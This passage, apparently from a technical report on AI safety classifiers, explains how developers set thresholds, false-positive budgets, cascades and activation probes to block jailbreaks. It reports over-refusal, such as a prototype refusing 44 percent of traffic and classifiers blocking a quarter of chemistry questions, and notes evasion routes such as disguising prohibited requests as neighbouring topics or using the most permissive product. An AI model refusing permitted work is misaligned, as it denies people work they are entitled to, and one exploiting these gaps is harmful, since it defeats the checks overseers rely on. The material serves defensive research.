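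The two users may be equally annoyed, but only the nurse's block counts as a false positive. Developers can therefore lower the false-positive rate without helping anyone. Suppose 300 of the 491 wrong flags in the general-traffic case came from researchers like this one, and the developer broadened the rules to prohibit their questions. The false-positive rate would fall from 0.049 to 0.019 percent, but the classifier would still block the same people (own calculation). It is more informative to have reviewers record, for each flag, whether the rules allow the content and, if they don't, whether the user appeared to be doing legitimate work.

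Retraining on better examples can fix only the misreadings. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as one option for future work, generating synthetic examples to teach a classifier the intended boundary between allowed and prohibited content. For the nurse, this could mean adding many harmless questions about infection control. More examples would not help the vaccine researcher, and might teach the classifier to block such questions more reliably. The developer would instead have to narrow the rule or exempt users whose work it has checked.

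Narrowing a rule can also lead reviewers to count concerning requests as harmless. In two other cases from the same report by Anthropic, researchers used Claude to design venom peptides and toxins, and the biological classifier let most of the work through. This was by design, since its rules were meant to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. If the classifier had blocked the work, a reviewer following the rules would have had to record false positives, even though Anthropic's own investigators found the work concerning.

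Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't separate good from bad uses in dual-use fields such as biology, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. The company proposes offering help with advanced biology only to vetted users, and it deliberately restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on Claude Fable 5. Users blocked under that policy need a change in the rules or in their access, and better training examples alone won't help them.

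### Why a high accuracy score can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector's quality with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, including many that would block far too much to be usable.

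Suppose that every attack scores higher than 94 percent of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6 percent. A threshold that blocks 5 percent of harmless prompts would then catch no attacks, even though the AUROC is a high 0.94.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, plus a simpler one based on how unusual the text is, on four open models and twelve families of jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts. Against attacks that add a specially built string of characters to a request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3. But at thresholds meant to block 5 percent of harmless prompts, it caught only 11.4 percent of these attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2 percent on Llama-3. On Llama-2, it caught all of them when the measured false-positive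 rate was allowed to rise from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

They also tested whether a threshold chosen on curated prompts keeps its false-positive rate on real ones. They set each detector to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of written instructions, then ran it on prompts from real users. MTK wrongly flagged 11.6 to 27.2 percent of ToxicChat's harmless prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5 percent. The small size of the Dolly sample did not explain the gap, since MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false positives.

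Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false-positive rates back to around 5 percent, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, for example, a linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4 to 70.5 percent. When false positives were limited to 1 percent, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average. In a million exchanges with 10 attacks, the best of these detectors would catch about 4 and could wrongly flag up to 10,000 harmless exchanges (own calculation).

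These figures don't carry over directly to the classifiers that large developers use. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and automatic tools assigned the harmless labels for WildChat. Each false-positive rate was measured on only 500 harmless prompts, too few to show how any detector performs at the rates Anthropic reports.

In an experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues, updating the MTK detector with examples of one attack made it worse at catching others, even though the limit on wrong blocks stayed at 5 percent. They replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious examples with examples of the attack it kept missing, then reset the threshold to meet that limit. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, detection of the targeted attack fell from 43.8 to 32.4 percent, and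 the average for the others fell from 47.2 to 9.5 percent.

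## Setting thresholds within a false-positive budget

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a developer needs a rule for where to stop. The usual rule is a false-positive budget, the highest rate of wrong blocks that the developer will accept. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the problem formally for detectors that read a model's internal signals, and the same statement fits any safety classifier:

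choose t to maximise d(t), subject to f(t) ≤ L

Here t is the threshold, d(t) is the share of attacks the classifier blocks at that threshold, f(t) is the false-positive rate, and L is the budget.

With a single classifier, the developer can find the best threshold by ranking a sample of harmless exchanges by score. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless exchanges but also fewer harmful ones, so the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the budget. In a sample of 100,000 exchanges, a budget of 0.1 percent allows 100 wrong blocks, so the developer sets the threshold at the 101st highest score and blocks everything above it.

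A threshold chosen this way has roughly an even chance of exceeding the budget on new traffic, because the sample may happen to contain too few difficult cases. Gao uses a stricter method that allows for this. To be 95 percent confident of staying within 0.1 percent, the developer could accept only 83 wrong blocks in the sample instead of 100 (own calculation). The method also gives a minimum number of harmless exchanges:

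n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − L)

where c is the confidence level. For a budget of 0.1 percent and 95 percent confidence, n is 2,995, and with so few exchanges the threshold has to be as high as the highest score among them. In one of Gao's experiments, the data contained only 23 independent harmless examples. That was too few to guarantee even a 10 percent limit, so Gao set no threshold at all.

A larger sample doesn't help if it differs from the traffic the classifier will handle. Gao also tested detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Two detectors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent of cases, but their actual rates were 18.7 and 20.0 percent.

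### The 2025 search over pairs of thresholds

Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier, and many different pairs use up the same budget. They therefore tried a range of pairs. For each one, they measured how many jailbreak attempts the whole system stopped and how many harmless prompts it refused. They ruled out any pair that broke one of three limits, and from the rest they chose the pair that stopped the most attempts. The limits were:

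- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than Claude had without classifiers;
- on WildChat prompts with a single turn, a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent;
- on OR-Bench, at most 5 percentage points more false positives than Claude had without classifiers.

As written, the single-turn limit applies to the total false-positive rate, not just the increase caused by the classifiers, so Claude's own mistaken refusals would count towards it. If, hypothetically, Claude alone wrongly refused 2 percent of those prompts, the classifiers could add only 3 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues give no reason for allowing ten times as many false positives on single-turn prompts as on longer conversations.

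A pair of thresholds has to meet all three limits, so the first limit it reaches determines how strict the system can be. Suppose a pair adds 0.3 points on multi-turn WildChat and 6 points on OR-Bench. The search rejects it because of OR-Bench, even though the increase on ordinary conversations is well below the limit. The developer then has to use higher thresholds, which let more attacks through, to avoid blocking prompts that few users send.

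The result also depends on the attacks in the test. Sharma and colleagues built their attacks by combining known techniques, such as ciphers, translation and rewording, and applying them to ten questions about chemical weapons. The search finds the best pair of thresholds for those attacks. A different pair might be better against a later jailbreak that gets past the input classifier more easily than any of them did.

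Sharma and colleagues built an earlier prototype for red teaming and put robustness well ahead of avoiding wrong blocks. The prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic.

### The 2026 limit and the use of public data

Cunningham and colleagues used a single limit instead of three. Before red teaming, they set thresholds so that the older pair of input and output classifiers refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, as did the new exchange classifier. This made the comparison fairer, since neither system could look more robust by refusing more of WildChat. In their first cascade, they applied the limit to the second classifier running alone.

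| Year | Test data | Limit | What counts towards the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | WildChat, several turns | 0.5 points | False positives added to Claude's own |
| 2025 | WildChat, single turn | 5% | All false positives |
| 2025 | OR-Bench | 5 points | False positives added to Claude's own |
| 2026 | WildChat | 0.1% | All blocks by the classifiers |

The 2026 limit of 0.1 percent is much lower but not directly comparable, because it includes any correct blocks of prohibited requests in WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues variously call it a refusal rate, a flag rate and a false-positive rate.

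All four limits apply to public datasets used in place of production traffic, and neither paper describes choosing thresholds to meet a limit on production traffic. Public data lets the developer avoid using its customers' conversations, but a rate on WildChat is only a rough guide to the rate on a real product. Cunningham and colleagues set the older pair and the exchange classifier to the same 0.1 percent rate on WildChat, yet the two systems refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent of production traffic. The systems guarded different models, so differences between users may explain part of the gap.

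In both cases, production refusals were below 0.1 percent. If Anthropic had been willing to refuse 0.1 percent of production traffic, it could have lowered the thresholds and caught more attacks. But on a product for chemists, a classifier that meets the limit on WildChat could easily far exceed it in use.

A public set also becomes less reliable if a developer uses it to decide what to fix. For example, if the developer adds training examples similar to the WildChat prompts that the last version wrongly blocked, the next version will probably improve more on WildChat than on production traffic, and the developer will choose a threshold that is too low. One remedy is to use public data for a first estimate, then adjust the threshold after a shadow deployment.

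### A retraining round under a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a false-positive budget of 0.1 percent. At a threshold of 0.7, its current classifier blocks 90 percent of test attacks and 0.08 percent of harmless exchanges. Red teamers find a new jailbreak, and the developer retrains the classifier to catch it. The table shows the result (all figures are invented).

| Version | Threshold | Attacks blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Within the budget? |
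|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.7 | 90% | 0.08% | Yes |
| Retrained | 0.7 | 97% | 0.16% | No |
| Retrained | 0.8 | 93% | 0.09% | Yes |

At the old threshold of 0.7, the retrained classifier misses 30 of 1,000 test attacks, down from 100 before retraining, but it wrongly blocks 1,600 of every million harmless exchanges, up from 800. To get back within the false-positive budget, the developer raises the threshold to 0.8. Wrong blocks fall to 900 per million, but missed attacks rise to 70, so the developer gives up four of the seven percentage points that retraining added to the detection rate.

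The comparison at a threshold of 0.7 is misleading because retraining can shift all of a classifier's scores. A score of 0.7 from the new version may correspond to 0.6 from the old one, so some of the seven points may come from stricter blocking rather than better recognition of attacks. Comparing the versions at similar rates of wrong blocks gives a more realistic gain of about three points. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold false-positive limits fixed when they test how larger classifiers and more training data affect the share of attacks caught.

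A higher overall rate can also hide the kind of loss that Tehabsim and colleagues found when they updated the MTK detector. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 test attacks use the new jailbreak, and the old version missed all of them. Its 900 correct blocks were then all among the 940 older attacks, a rate of 95.7 percent. At a threshold of 0.8, the retrained version blocks 58 of the 60 new attacks but only 872 of the older ones, or 92.8 percent, so it has become worse against older attacks even though its total has risen to 930. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend regression tests to check whether a new version has become especially vulnerable to one type of jailbreak while appearing better overall.

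With a fixed false-positive budget, training that helps the classifier recognise harmless requests can also help it catch attacks, because it allows a lower threshold. Sharma and colleagues removed the training examples generated from the list of allowed content, then added them back. Adding them back improved robustness by more than 40 percent, probably because the examples helped the classifier recognise the kind of harmless prompts used to set its thresholds.

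The developer can also keep the lower threshold and accept more wrong blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this kind of trade-off. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

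### Sharing one budget between two classifiers

When either of two classifiers can block an exchange, their combined false-positive rate is

f = f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the separate rates and f₁₂ is the share of harmless exchanges that both would block. If the developer sets each classifier to 0.1 percent, the combined rate can be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 0.2 percent, if they never make the same one. The shares of attacks caught combine in the same way, so a second classifier helps only with attacks that the first one misses.

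The table shows three ways to divide a budget of 0.1 percent (invented figures).

| Wrongly blocked by the input classifier | By the output classifier | By both | Combined rate | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 88% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 93% |
| 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 90% |

All three pairs of thresholds block equally many harmless requests, but the second pair stops the most attacks. A developer could find it by starting from the first pair and gradually moving part of the false-positive budget from the input classifier to the output classifier. Each shift is worthwhile as long as the output classifier catches more additional attacks than the input classifier newly misses. Sharma and colleagues automated this process by searching over pairs of thresholds.

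The developer can instead combine the scores and set a single threshold. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the raw scores from two classifiers, then chose a threshold at which the combination refused 0.1 percent of WildChat. This changes which exchanges the system blocks. Suppose that each classifier alone has a threshold of 0.7, while their average has a threshold of 0.6. An exchange that scores 0.75 and 0.35 would be blocked if either classifier could act alone, but its average of 0.55 lets it through. An exchange that scores 0.65 on both would get past each classifier separately, but the average blocks it. (The scores are invented.)

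Averaging works best when the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe and a small language model ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two language models did. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe and the small model together let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone, and fewer than the two language models combined, which take more compute to run. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used to report the results, which may slightly overstate how well the combinations work, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small model.

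Developers also have to divide a budget between subjects, because a product with several classifiers can block harmless exchanges more often than any one of them does. If a product has five classifiers, for subjects such as chemical weapons, biology and cyberattacks, and each may wrongly block 0.1 percent of harmless exchanges, the product could wrongly block up to 0.5 percent.

### What a tighter limit costs in missed attacks

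Suppose the retrained classifier from the example blocks 84 percent of attacks and 0.04 percent of harmless exchanges at a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 prevented 700 wrong blocks per million harmless exchanges and let through another 4 percent of attacks. Raising it again to 0.9 prevents another 500 wrong blocks but lets through another 9 percent of attacks. The tradeoff often worsens like this because the first increases mainly release borderline harmless requests, while later ones reach the scores that most attacks receive.

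Gao measured how much detection falls when the limit on false positives is tightened, though not for attacks. A detector of high-stakes requests caught 74.2 percent of them with a 10 percent limit and 64.2 percent with a 5 percent limit. For a detector that predicted whether a model would refuse, the same change reduced the share of refusals caught from 78.2 to 71.9 percent. Both limits are at least fifty times looser than the 0.1 percent that Cunningham and colleagues used, so these results don't show how much detection a developer would lose by tightening that limit further.

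Attackers can retry, so a small loss of detection can matter more than it appears. If each attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, ten attempts give a 26 percent chance of at least one success. At 7 percent, the chance is 52 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a method that works will use it again. An average over a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of whether a universal jailbreak exists, so developers continue to pay red teamers to look for one.

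A higher threshold can also delay a block, and the user keeps whatever appeared before the cut-off. Sharma and colleagues looked at 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7 percent. In 117 cases, the user would have received harmful information before the block. A higher threshold would probably increase this number, but a test that only records whether the system eventually blocked each answer would miss the change.

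### Who should set the limit

Developers currently set these limits themselves, and the right number is hard to determine. Gao mentions an alternative to a fixed budget, in which the developer assigns a value to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, then chooses the threshold with the highest net benefit. In the example, suppose that 10 in every million exchanges are attacks. Lowering the retrained classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would then, on average, catch 0.4 more attacks per million exchanges and block 700 more harmless exchanges. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 1,750 times as much harm as a wrong block. If 100 in every million were attacks, the ratio would be 175 (own calculations).

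Many people would accept either ratio to block help with a chemical weapon, but they might accept neither to block help with a crude phishing email. The calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but it requires estimates of how common attacks are and how much harm they do, both of which are very uncertain. A fixed budget avoids these estimates and is easier to check, although a round number such as 0.1 percent can hide the same judgement about which ratio is acceptable.

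The developer knows its classifiers and users best, but it has a reason to set the limit on wrong blocks too low. It loses customers when it blocks harmless work, while much of the harm from a successful attack would fall on people who never use its product. A government has nearly the opposite incentive, because officials will take the blame for a catastrophe but not for thousands of interrupted coding sessions.

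The events behind *Redeploying Fable 5* are an example of the second kind of pressure. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both for all users. It then trained the stricter classifier while working closely with the government, which lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, so the technique had not exposed a danger unique to its models. If that is right, users faced more wrong blocks for little gain in safety. However, Anthropic had an interest in presenting the incident as minor.

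Anthropic does not describe a fixed budget in this case. It says that it deliberately blocks some requests it considers likely to be harmless, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It gives no figure for the margin. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users may see more false positives as the company refines its classifiers against new threats, but the comment concerned different Fable 5 safeguards, which restrict work on developing advanced AI models.

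The limit is more useful if the developer commits to it before seeing the results of a retraining round, no matter who sets it. Otherwise the developer can choose whichever limit makes the new classifier acceptable. In the example, a developer that wanted the 97 percent detection rate could decide afterwards that blocking 0.16 percent of harmless exchanges was reasonable. Publishing the limit along with the test data would let outsiders see when the limit changed.

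### Separate limits for products and subjects

An overall limit on false positives doesn't protect any particular group of users. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked 26 percent of graduate-level chemistry questions. If such questions made up one in every thousand exchanges, these errors would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, so the product could still stay within a budget of 0.1 percent.

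Gao suggests two alternatives: holding every group to the same limit, or giving each group its own. Under a shared limit, the classifier would need a much higher threshold in chemistry to wrongly block only 0.1 percent of advanced questions, and it would then catch fewer attacks in the subject where the attacks are. Separate limits let the developer accept more wrong blocks in chemistry, because a missed attack there is more serious, while keeping them rare for everyone else.

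Anthropic made an extreme choice of this kind when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for people in every other field. The block becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, because biologists bear nearly all of the burden of a decision that mostly benefits other people.

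Separate limits for different users can reduce this conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create considerable friction for some researchers, and it gives vetted life-science institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics. Anthropic gives some manually vetted users access to models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model released under two names. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to users in trusted access programmes and has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

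Vetting matters because attackers can choose which product to use. If a developer sets a higher threshold on its coding tool than on its chat product, and anyone can sign up for either, people with prohibited questions will take them to the coding tool. The developer's overall protection is then close to that of its most permissive product. Limits that vary by subject have a similar weakness if the system infers the subject from the request's wording, since an attacker can present a question about toxins as one about food processing.

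Each limit also needs its own sample of harmless exchanges. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 299 independent harmless toxicology exchanges to have 95 percent confidence in a 1 percent limit for that subject, and 2,995 for a 0.1 percent limit (own calculations). It has to find these in its traffic and have someone confirm that the rules allow them, which is slow for a rare subject. Gao reports separate results for groups of AgentDojo tasks but does not claim to control the false-alarm rate in each, because several groups contained too few examples.

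## Changing the classifier between rounds to reduce wrong blocks

Moving a threshold trades missed attacks against wrong blocks, so a developer who wants fewer of both has to change the classifier itself. After their prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of allowed content, varied the training data more and switched to a smaller underlying model. The new version refused about 1.74 percent of traffic under the same rules and stopped more attacks in a sample from the earlier red teaming. Nobody had yet attacked the new version directly, so it may have been weaker than that result suggests. The comparison also doesn't show which change helped most, but smaller experiments tested some of them separately.

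### Adding wrongly blocked topics to the allowed list

One such change is a feedback loop in which the developer reviews the harmless requests that the current classifier blocked, adds recurring topics to the constitution's list of allowed content, and retrains the classifier on examples generated from the longer list.

For example, the published list for chemical weapons includes the chemistry of fermentation in food production. If that entry were missing and the classifier kept blocking brewers, the developer could add it and generate thousands of examples about beer, yoghurt and bread. The correction would then cover many more requests than the few blocked ones that reviewers saw. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for how much the loop reduced false positives in their preliminary experiments.

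A new entry can also let attacks through, because attackers disguise prohibited requests as harmless ones on neighbouring topics. The developer should therefore repeat the attack tests after extending the list, even if the only aim was to reduce wrong blocks.

The allowed list also affects how many attacks a classifier catches. Sharma and colleagues measured a gain of over 40 percent in robustness, which came from the list itself, since the versions with and without it kept the same pool of ordinary harmless text. They don't say whether the figure means percentage points or a relative increase. If the version without the list caught 50 percent of attacks, a gain of 40 percentage points would raise this to 90 percent, but a relative gain of 40 percent would raise it only to 70 percent. In the second case, a classifier retrained without the list would miss 20 of every 70 attacks it had caught,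 or about 29 percent (own calculation).

The list has three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry that a chemical-weapons classifier should ignore, such as phishing. Removing any one part made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single part mattered most for both classifiers, so a developer can't safely keep only the entries closest to the prohibited subject.

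The choice of underlying model matters for a similar reason. Sharma and colleagues got better results from a model that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text than from one trained further to be helpful and harmless. They suggest that the further training leaves habits that conflict with the constitution. For example, the model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution prohibits only those related to chemical weapons.

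Using a larger classifier can also reduce wrong blocks. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes, each set to catch 20 percent of attacks, the larger ones generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry exam questions. A deployed system needs to catch a far higher share of attacks, and the benefit could be quite different at that level.

### Choosing harmless training data

Classifiers also need ordinary harmless text to learn what most requests look like. Sharma and colleagues collected theirs from outside contractors and used no production data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their harmless data includes real user traffic with personal information removed, questions from capability tests, and synthetic prompts from unrelated projects. Google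 DeepMind also trains them on "hard negatives", harmless examples that a detector could easily mistake for attacks.

Real traffic matches what the classifier will see in use, but it contains attacks that nobody has labelled. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, read the 1,200 that had produced apparently toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. A developer who labelled the whole sample harmless would have taught the classifier to allow those 54. The unread prompts may have contained more jailbreaks.

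Developers differ on whether to train on harmless examples that closely resemble prohibited content. Sharma and colleagues left out the ones produced by automated attack generation because they considered them noise. Suppose a model has to write a harmless counterpart to a request for help evading a supplier's checks, and it produces a question about which details suppliers look at. The rules might prohibit that question too. If it is labeled harmless in the training data and a near-identical question is labeled harmful, the classifier will tend to give both a middling score, and no threshold can separate them.

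*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It presents an input classifier trained on about 1.26 million generated examples, of which 47.9 percent are harmless prompts written to be close to a prohibited category and 17.2 percent are ordinary harmless prompts. The pipeline creates the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts as matched sets, then filters them for quality. The makeup of the training data doesn't by itself show that the classifier blocks fewer harmless requests.

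Work on language models' own refusals provides more direct evidence. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that safety training with a general set of harmless instructions made models refuse many harmless requests. They refused far fewer when the harmless data reused innocent parts of the harmful prompts. For example, if many harmful prompts ask for a step-by-step guide, a model may start refusing step-by-step guides in general, unless it also sees harmless requests for them in training.

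These findings are compatible if near-boundary examples improve a classifier when labeled correctly and make it worse when mislabeled. Sharma and colleagues' experience is consistent with this, since data from automated attack generation had improved their earlier prototype. They recommend checking that generated attacks get harmful answers from an unrestricted model and that the "harmless" prompts stay away from the boundary. A developer who wants training examples closer to the boundary will probably have to pay experts to label them.

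### Giving suspicious exchanges a second check

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascades, the user sees no refusal if the second classifier clears an exchange that the first one flagged. The first classifier flagged about 10 percent of traffic in the original cascade and 5.5 percent in the later version with a probe. These would have been the block rates if every flag had led to a refusal.

The wrong-block rate of a cascade is

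f = e × r

where e is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on and r is the share of those that the second stage blocks. Since the later system flagged only 0.05 percent of all traffic, its second stage cleared all but about one in 110 of the exchanges it checked (own calculation).

The same multiplication lowers the share of attacks that the cascade stops. If the first stage sends 99 percent of attacks to the second, and the second blocks 95 percent of those, the cascade stops about 94 percent of attacks. The second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses, so the first stage's threshold has to be very low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

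If the second classifier alone makes the final decision, a cascade therefore can't catch more attacks than that classifier would by checking all traffic. The main advantage of a cascade is its lower cost. In the original cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. Running the first on all traffic and the second on a tenth of it costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 percent of the cost of running the second on everything (own calculation). The developer can spend the savings on a larger second classifier, which should make fewer mistakes.

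Red teaming found no clear loss of protection. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They found two in 226,000 queries against a single exchange classifier and five in 569,000 against the cascade, or about 0.009 per thousand queries each. With so few vulnerabilities, the true rates could easily differ by a factor of two or more. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks against the cascade, though these took substantial effort and automated tools.

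Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the score from a first-stage probe. A request with a low score goes through, one with a high score counts as an attack, and a language model decides the cases in between, which were about 8 percent of the total. The combination had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. They measured error as a weighted sum of missed attacks and false positives, with false positives on ordinary harmless data weighted most heavily. Because the probe can block a harmless request by itself, the upper threshold needs its own limit on wrong blocks.

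### Smoothing a probe's scores

Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to give a raw score, z. A score above zero means the exchange is more likely harmful than not. The guarded model calculates its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

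Scores for single tokens are erratic. The name of a poison in a crime novel might produce one very high score in a harmless chapter, and a system that stops the answer at the first high score would cut the chapter off there. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average each score with the 15 before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If the poison's name scores 12 and the 15 tokens before it score −3 each, the average is −2.1, which is still well on the harmless side. A passage of 16 tokens that each score 2 averages 2, so sustained evidence of harm still counts even though no single token stands out. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in their tests, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

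In deployment, they replace this with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

A smaller α gives more protection against a single spike. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe with an α of 0.5, a value from earlier work at Anthropic. At that value, the average in the example would jump from −3 to 4.5, and the system might block the chapter. With an α of about 0.12, which roughly matches a 16-token window, the average would rise only to −1.2 (own calculations).

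Cunningham and colleagues also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. An ordinary loss would count the error at each token equally. Theirs is a weighted sum:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × errorₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here pₜ is the probability of harm that corresponds to the averaged score z̄ₜ, and errorₜ is −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless exchange and −ln(pₜ) for a harmful one. The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and is set to 1. The sums begin at the sixteenth token, once a full window is available.

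If a harmless exchange has 100 averaged scores of −3 and one of 3, the average error under the ordinary loss is only about 0.08, because the high score is one of 101 errors. Under the weighted loss, the high score receives about 80 percent of the total weight, and the loss is about 2.5, roughly 30 times as large (own calculation). Training therefore strongly penalizes any score that remains high after averaging, which is appropriate because one such score is enough to block a user.

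The weighting also helps with harmful exchanges that start innocently. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to prohibited content. An ordinary loss would train the probe to give that paragraph a 0.5 probability of harm. The weighted loss gives very little weight to tokens with low scores, so the probe can score the paragraph as harmless and raise its score only when the prohibited content appears.

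Cunningham and colleagues tested these changes on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Every version of the probe refused 0.1 percent of WildChat. The version with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change alone reduced that number, and the version with both let the fewest through.

They cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Long inputs are a particular problem for probes because each additional token could set off a false alarm. If harmless text set off a false alarm once every 100,000 tokens on average (an invented rate), a 300-token question would contain at least one about 0.3 percent of the time and a 20,000-token document about 18 percent of the time. Kramár and colleagues found that an existing type of probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole text, triggered too often on long inputs. The probe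 they selected takes weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest. Training on long texts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results, so they used long texts only for testing.

### Combining the probe with the second classifier

In the final system from Cunningham and colleagues, the second classifier doesn't decide alone. For each exchange that the probe passes on, the system calculates

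final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose that the system blocks exchanges with a final score above zero, and the second classifier correctly gives a harmless exchange a score of −4. If the probe's score was 2, the final score is −0.7 and the exchange goes through. If the probe's score was 4, the final score is 0.4 and the system blocks it. A large error in the probe's score can therefore outweigh a correct score from the second classifier. This may matter most for scientists, because the probe tends to flag their harmless requests.

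Combining the probe with the second classifier helps because they tend to miss different attacks. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic, because their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against the combined system. At the rate for the earlier cascade, they would have found between one and two (own calculation), so this is only weak evidence of better protection.

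### Retraining every week on the classifier's own labels

If developers didn't need people to label new data, they could retrain much more often. Piet and colleagues tested this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless WildChat prompts, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favoring those that were popular or rising in popularity, and inserted a harmful question into each. The dates therefore partly simulate how jailbreaks spread.

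The researchers trained an input classifier, a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, on human labels for the first month's prompts. Each week after that, the current classifier labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added these labels to the training data as if they were all correct. They then retrained the classifier on all the data collected so far and used it for the following week. For comparison, they tested a classifier they never retrained and another they retrained each week on correct labels.

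| Training | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, weekly retraining reduced missed attacks from 42 to 3 per thousand, and retraining on correct labels did no better than retraining on the classifier's own. At 1 percent, the improvement is within Piet and colleagues' margin of error of 2 percentage points for the classifier trained once. A rate of 0.1 percent means only about 20 harmless prompts in the whole dataset were wrongly flagged, so a few unusual prompts could noticeably change the result.

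Retraining the classifier on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, that question enters the next training set labelled harmful, and the next version becomes more likely to block similar ones. Likewise, an attack it misses enters the training set labelled harmless.

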